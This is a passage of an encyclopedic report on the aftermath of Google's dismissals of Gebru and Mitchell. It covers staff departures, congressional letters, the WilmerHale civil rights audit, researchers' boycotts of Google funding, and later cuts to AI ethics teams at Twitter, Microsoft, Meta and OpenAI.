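By June 2021, Google had not replaced either Gebru or Mitchell. The ten remaining members of the team took turns running the weekly meeting and chose two colleagues to keep other departments informed of the team's work, which had been an important part of Mitchell's job. Many talked every day in a private messaging group, and they asked their former managers for advice. Newer members did not always know whom to ask about their salaries or how to access internal research tools. Several sources told Ghaffary that Croak was too senior to run the team from day to day, though they described her as apologetic in meetings and willing to listen. Google declined to comment on the team.

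The headcount is nevertheless surprisingly stable. Gebru and Mitchell had led a team of about 12, so ten would remain if only the two of them had left. Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) mentions several resignations from the unit in February 2021, but the two protest resignations that news outlets reported in detail that month were by engineers elsewhere in the company.

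David Baker, a director of engineering who worked on user safety, left Google on 19 January 2021 after 16 years, a month before Mitchell's dismissal. In a letter dated 5 January, he wrote that Gebru's exit had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler" (KEYT, *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*). He added that Google could not claim to believe in diversity while ignoring the absence of many voices from its own offices (The Wire, *Two Google Employees Resign Over Firing of AI Ethics Researcher Timnit Gebru*). Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, also quit, blaming the company's treatment of Gebru and of the recruiter April Curley. By June, Ghaffary counted at least four employees who had given Gebru's firing as a reason for leaving.

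### Bengio's resignation

Bengio, the most senior person to go, announced his resignation on 6 April 2021, after about 14 years at Google, and left on 28 April. In his email to staff, he wrote of "other exciting opportunities" and of how hard it is to organise a large team for ambitious research and inclusion. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, noted that he mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. Reuters reported in *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* that, according to people who knew the situation, the firings had influenced him.

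Only unnamed sources have said that Bengio resigned in protest, but their claim is plausible. In December he had written on Facebook that he was stunned by Gebru's removal, which nobody had consulted him about. He also had other reasons to leave. Google had reduced his responsibilities in February, and in May Apple hired him, reportedly to lead a new AI research unit under John Giannandrea, another former Google manager (Dave and Nellis, in *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings*). A farewell email is poor evidence of anyone's motives, because people who leave for a competitor rarely use it to air grievances.

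### Hanna, Dylan Baker and the racialised organisation

Hanna and Dylan Baker (not the David Baker mentioned above) announced their departures on 2 February 2022. Hanna left that day and Baker at the end of the month. Both joined the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit Gebru had founded two months earlier. Hanna became its director of research. Their resignation letters, which the Tech Workers Coalition reprinted together, are the fullest explanations anyone on the team gave for leaving (Hanna and Baker (2022), in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*).

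Baker had joined in 2017 through a programme that offered a very diverse group of graduates lower-paid, fixed-term engineering jobs. In the letter, Baker described a growing distrust of a company whose managers praised diversity while the people it hired looked the same every year, and whose perks excluded the temporary and contract workers who made up over half its workforce. Baker concluded that Google's leaders no longer saw any reason to let employees influence the company if that hindered growth.

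Hanna wrote that she was quitting "because I'm tired", but most of her letter is a sociological argument. She drew on work by Melissa Wooten, Lucius Couloute and Victor Ray, who study organisations as racialised, meaning that their ordinary rules and routines distribute power and rewards by race, even when no rule mentions race and no manager is openly racist. Hanna saw the problem in how technology companies recruit, rank their staff and make money. Her examples were performance reviews that ignored the extra care work women had done during the pandemic, and hiring committees that turned down candidates of colour without having to answer to the managers who wanted them.

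Hanna took her method from the scholar Sara Ahmed, who treats complaints as a source of knowledge about institutions. Someone who files a complaint learns who can delay it, which rules are unwritten, and who has to follow the written ones exactly. Hanna applied this to Google's review of the Stochastic Parrots paper. Dean had said that Google's reviews involved a wide range of experts, including social scientists. Hanna, one of the few social scientists on the staff, called this "patently false". She also said that Google often waived the review deadline for others.

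Her theory predicts this kind of uneven enforcement. But managers may have enforced the deadline for reasons other than race, such as the paper's criticism of an important product or Gebru's earlier clashes with them. Separating these causes would require comparing how Google treated other authors' late papers on equally awkward subjects, and Google has not released the records. Hanna also wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru, and that an executive once could not present the survey answers of Black women in the division because there were too few to keep them anonymous. If accurate, both claims show how few Black women worked there, but not which rules or decisions kept them out.

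Google thanked Hanna and Baker for their contributions and told Engadget that it was expanding its work on responsible AI. That summer, Hanna said in an AlgorithmWatch interview, *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022), that large technology companies rarely pay for research that goes against their own interests. She wanted DAIR to involve, from the start, the people AI affects.

If nobody else had joined or left since June 2021, about eight members of the Ethical AI team remained. News reports focused on the people who left, so much less is known about why others stayed. One employee in the wider research department told Ghaffary that colleagues there strongly disapproved of how Google had forced Gebru out but felt responsible for continuing their work. The employee said it would be "irresponsible for no one who cares about ethics to be here".

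### The unit up to 2026

Croak still led the organisation in June 2022, when it was called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. In 2024 Google reportedly split up Gennai's Responsible Innovation team and moved responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind, the lab that develops its Gemini models. In 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped the list of forbidden uses that had been in force in 2021, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

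Dean then left in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Later that month, news emerged that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs department, which handles public policy and relations with governments, in early September. The team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the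 team would lose access.

The worry resembles the one from 2021, when Google placed the Ethical AI team in an organisation that reported to Dean. This time the team would be placed alongside the company's lobbyists, further from the engineers who build the models. Its work differs from the Ethical AI team's, though, and it is unclear how many of the 90 people, if any, came from Croak's organisation, so the figure cannot be used to judge whether her promise of 200 researchers was kept.

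## Responses from Congress and researchers, and the effect on other ethics teams

### Three letters from Congress

The first letter from Congress came two months before Mitchell's dismissal. On 16 December 2020, the day the Ethical AI team sent its demands, nine members wrote to Pichai about Gebru's exit. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon led the group, which included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020) reported that they asked whether Google would review Gebru's dismissal and what rules it had for publishing research. They also asked for concrete plans to deal with bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research and Google's lack of diversity.

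Clarke also sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would have made large companies evaluate some of their algorithms. Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee who wrote a newsletter for critics of the company, thought the letter would help her whether or not Google replied. He argued in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru* (alphabetworkers, 2020) that silence would strengthen the case for such a law, while an answer would concede that the company was subject to government oversight.

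The nine members were not writing as a committee with subpoena power, so they could not compel an answer, and there is no public record of a reply. On language models, Google came closest to answering in its AI Principles update for 2021. A rotating council of senior executives had discussed the models that year and decided that research could "continue cautiously", but that Google should not launch such a model without a full review against its principles. This rule applied to products and did not settle how Google would treat researchers who wrote critical papers.

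In the second letter, dated 1 June 2021, Democratic senators Booker, Wyden, Mark Warner, Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a racial equity audit by outside experts in civil rights and law. Most of their examples were products. According to Fox Business' *Sen. Booker, Dem lawmakers urge Google to conduct 'racial equity audit'* (2021), they cited an image recognition tool that reportedly labelled a thermometer an "electronic device" in a light-skinned hand and a "gun" in a dark-skinned one. They also cited the dermatology app, and advertising that hid housing and job offers from Black people.

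It is unclear whether the senators wrote about Mitchell. KPBS's *Senate Democrats Urge Google To Investigate Racial Bias In Its Tools*, an NPR report, and The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Google to conduct racial equity audit* mention Gebru but not Mitchell. But TheGrio's *Senate Dems push for Google racial equity audit* (2021), citing Politico, reports that the senators addressed both dismissals. Gebru was the more obvious example because the senators complained that Alphabet had failed to make its products and workplaces "safe for Black people". At the time, 3.7 percent of Google's American staff were Black. Google did not answer NPR's or Fox Business' requests for comment.

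On 7 June, Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke and Jan Schakowsky, a representative from Illinois, sent a third letter with eight colleagues to support the senators. In the press release from Clarke's office, Schakowsky cited Gebru's firing as proof that Alphabet was not serious about bias. Nobody quoted in the release mentioned Mitchell.

The release also contains a disagreement that later became important. Clarke's office called for a "self-audit", while Rashad Robinson, the president of the civil rights group Color Of Change, wanted an independent audit and warned against methods developed by "compromised consultants and corporate law firms".

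### The audit Google published

Alphabet hired the corporate law firm WilmerHale to conduct a civil rights audit in September 2021, three months after the two June letters, but kept the audit quiet for a year and a half. In April 2022, while the lawyers were at work, the company urged its shareholders to reject a proposal for a racial equity audit. It told them that it had retained Debo Adegbile, a partner at WilmerHale, to advise on equity, but not that he was leading an audit, according to The Washington Post's *Google conducting civil rights audit, caving to years of pressure*.

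The campaign for a racial equity audit continued. Color Of Change (2022) argued that Google's Black workers faced a hostile work environment, lower pay and limits on their careers, and that the company had fired workers who organised over ethical concerns and tried to form a union. Activists and workers also appealed to Google's founders, and one of the workers cited the dismissals of Gebru and the recruiter April Curley (The Hill, *Activists, workers press Google founders to support racial equity audit*). Investors filed another audit proposal for 2023 but withdrew it after reaching an agreement with Alphabet, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of shareholders with religious and social aims. Google published the audit on 3 March 2023.

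Google calls the audit voluntary. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, but the lawmakers, the campaigners and the shareholders were all asking for much the same thing, so it is hard to say whose request influenced Google. The shareholders may have influenced the audit's publication more than the decision to start it, since Alphabet had hired the firm seven months before it opposed their 2022 proposal.

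WilmerHale's lawyers conducted more than 200 interviews with employees for the *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023) and consulted over a dozen civil rights organisations and other outsiders. They examined Google's workplace, products, and economic and charitable programmes. Adegbile was well qualified, having held senior posts at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and served on the US Commission on Civil Rights. But WilmerHale was working for Alphabet, and it left confidential and legally privileged material out of the published text.

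WilmerHale's review of Google was gentler than Facebook's 2020 audit, which had described some of that company's decisions as "vexing and heartbreaking". The law firm praised Google's commitment to civil rights as "real and tangible" and then made recommendations. It noted, for example, that Google's rules for inclusive hiring were optional, so some managers might not follow them. It also advised YouTube to review its policy on people who deliberately misgender others, one of the points Malay Mail (2023) highlighted.

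The report contains little about what happened to the Ethical AI team and does not name Gebru or Mitchell. The lawyers wrote that they had reviewed Google's "responsible AI research policies and practices", and they also looked at how Google investigates staff complaints, but they published no findings on research review or complaint investigations. Their advice on AI concerned the central teams that check products against the AI Principles. They thought these teams needed more knowledge of individual products and the capacity to cover the whole company.

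WilmerHale's review does not seem to be the audit of the AI organisation that Maggie Johnson had announced in February 2021. Johnson had expected hard recommendations, but WilmerHale's were mostly extensions of what Google was already doing.

Google's executives softened their tone. James Manyika, who joined Google in January 2022 as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, told Fortune (2022) that it was "unfortunate" that Gebru left under those circumstances and that "perhaps it could have been handled differently". The admission was easier for him because he had not been at Google when she left.

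### Researchers who refused Google's money

Unlike Congress, researchers could withdraw their cooperation with Google. In December 2020, some began declining to review papers from Google's AI researchers. After Mitchell's dismissal, the protest spread to sponsorship and grants.

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on the social effects of algorithms, was the first organisation to act. Google had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. A little over a week after Google fired Mitchell, Michael Ekstrand, who helped run the conference's sponsorship, confirmed to VentureBeat that the conference had suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. He said that having Google as a sponsor would not be "in the best interests of the community".

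FAccT was hardly neutral, since Gebru had co-founded it, Mitchell was one of that year's programme chairs, and it was about to publish the Stochastic Parrots paper. Ekstrand said Gebru had no part in the decision. The break with Google was incomplete, because DeepMind, which had the same parent company, remained a sponsor.

The best-documented refusal of Google funding came from Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Canada. He had applied for a Google grant for early-career academics in late November 2020, partly because he thought Google was building an excellent ethical AI team. Gebru's employment there ended about a week later. On 10 March 2021, Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies use software that purportedly detects emotions. He turned it down that Friday "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell" and their team, according to *Google wants to give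 researchers money*, a CNN article carried by KTVZ. His department had enough money, but he acknowledged that many colleagues could not afford to do the same.

Google told CNN that it had awarded more than 6,500 academic and research grants in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to reject one. Almost everyone else was still taking the money. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would not accept more. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, was one of two academics who boycotted an invitation-only robotics event. She complained that nobody had yet apologised to Gebru and Mitchell.

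On 10 May 2021, three groups that support under-represented researchers stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and Curley, and wrote that Google had set "a dangerous precedent for what type of research, advocacy, and retaliation is permissible". They asked the company to allow research critical of its own products and invited its leaders to a meeting. According to The Next Web (2021), none of the three had rejected a corporate sponsor before. Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 the previous year. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, so here too some of the protest came from people close to her.

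None of this cost Google money. It kept Stark's $60,000 and, if it would otherwise have repeated its gifts to the two groups, another $35,000 a year. The biggest machine learning conferences did not follow FAccT. The president of ICML, one of these conferences, said it was open to Google's sponsorship for 2021. The year before, sponsors of ICML and its rival NeurIPS had paid $10,000 or $20,000 for a listing.

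Google lost contact with people it wanted to hire and some of its standing with researchers. At a staff meeting, an employee asked Dean about outsiders who now planned to read Google's papers "with more skepticism". He answered that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing first-rate work, including on responsible AI. In May 2021 he told CNET that the affair had caused a real "reputational hit" but that Google had to move past it, according to The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O*. Dean had good reason to play down the damage, so his admission is better evidence of it than the critics' statements. He made it just after Google had presented LaMDA, a new large language model, as central to its future, so the damage had evidently not changed the company's plans for the technology that the Stochastic Parrots paper was about.

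### Ethics teams at other companies

Critics also expected the affair to do harm beyond Google. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, told VentureBeat she feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then leave them "effectively muzzled from speaking". She wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. If she was right, ethics teams elsewhere would probably have become more timid or smaller after 2021.

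Twitter, by contrast, at first expanded its machine learning ethics team. Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known critic of biased algorithms, took over the team in February 2021, the month of Mitchell's dismissal, and Twitter hired other outspoken researchers to join her. In May, only months after Google had tried to stop Gebru and Mitchell from publishing, the team published a study of the software that cropped pictures on Twitter. The study found that the software slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people, and Twitter stopped using it for most images.

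Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff within days. Wired reported that Chowdhury's team was among those cut, and CNBC later reported that only one member had kept their job. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. That explains the layoffs, but not why this team lost nearly everyone when the company lost half its staff. Musk evidently thought he could do without the team, and there is no sign that he was thinking of Google.

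Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Platformer reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation the previous October had reduced it to about seven, and that Microsoft had since eliminated the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts. In a recording of the October meeting obtained by Platformer, a vice president told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. The reporters mentioned Gebru's case as an earlier example of the same tension.

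Microsoft closed a team whose job was to work directly with designers and question their plans. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees did this work, 129 of them full time. A year later, Microsoft counted more than 400, over half of them full time.

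Meta, the owner of Facebook, broke up two such groups. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of roughly two dozen people, who had studied possible harms from new products. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, whose size it did not disclose, and moved most of the members to generative AI work. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its main products and would keep investing in safety. Specialists who work beside engineers may catch more problems, but they then report to managers whose job is to ship the product.

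More recent changes have mostly affected teams working on advanced AI. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team and reassigned its six or seven members. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation. That summer, Google moved about 90 people from DeepMind to its public affairs department.

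### Did Google's case cause the cuts?

The departures at Google did not necessarily cause the later cuts at other companies. The layoffs at Twitter came 21 months after Mitchell's dismissal. By late 2022, technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were laying off staff in every department. ChatGPT appeared that November and set off a race to release products. Either development could have led to the cuts at Microsoft and Meta even if Gebru and Mitchell had never left Google.

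Reporters also cover the closing of an ethics team but seldom its growth. A fair test would need yearly headcounts, starting before 2020, for ethics teams and other research teams at many companies. The companies do not publish these figures, and Google would not give any even for its promise to double its ethics staff.

Publication counts are a partial substitute for direct evidence of the effect on other ethics teams. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Ahmed, Das and colleagues analysed more than six million research articles and 32 million patent citations. They found that most AI companies published little or nothing on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Even the leading companies published far less on these subjects than on conventional AI, and company patents rarely drew on the responsible AI literature. The study shows how small the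 field is within industry, but it cannot isolate the effect of one dispute at one company. Papers are also a poor measure of the work of people who mainly advise product teams.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. They described three obstacles. Companies organised work around product launches, which left little time for ethical questions. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers depended on. As a result, raising a problem was a personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

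Much of this would be familiar to anyone who had worked on Mitchell's team, which is a reason to doubt that her dismissal made ethics teams weak. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, first released in June 2020, six months before Gebru's exit, supports that doubt. Rakova, Yang and colleagues, including Chowdhury, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for the study. The practitioners already complained that their companies acted mainly under outside pressure and that nobody's performance targets rewarded the work.

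Google's case could still have affected other companies in ways that headcounts don't show. Executives elsewhere might have concluded that an independent team with famous leaders was a liability, and that ethics specialists were safer inside product groups. Meta's reorganisation fits that theory and Meta's own explanation equally well. Researchers might also have dropped awkward projects before anyone forbade them. Finding out would require asking both the executives who closed these teams and the people who worked in them whether Google's case influenced their decisions.
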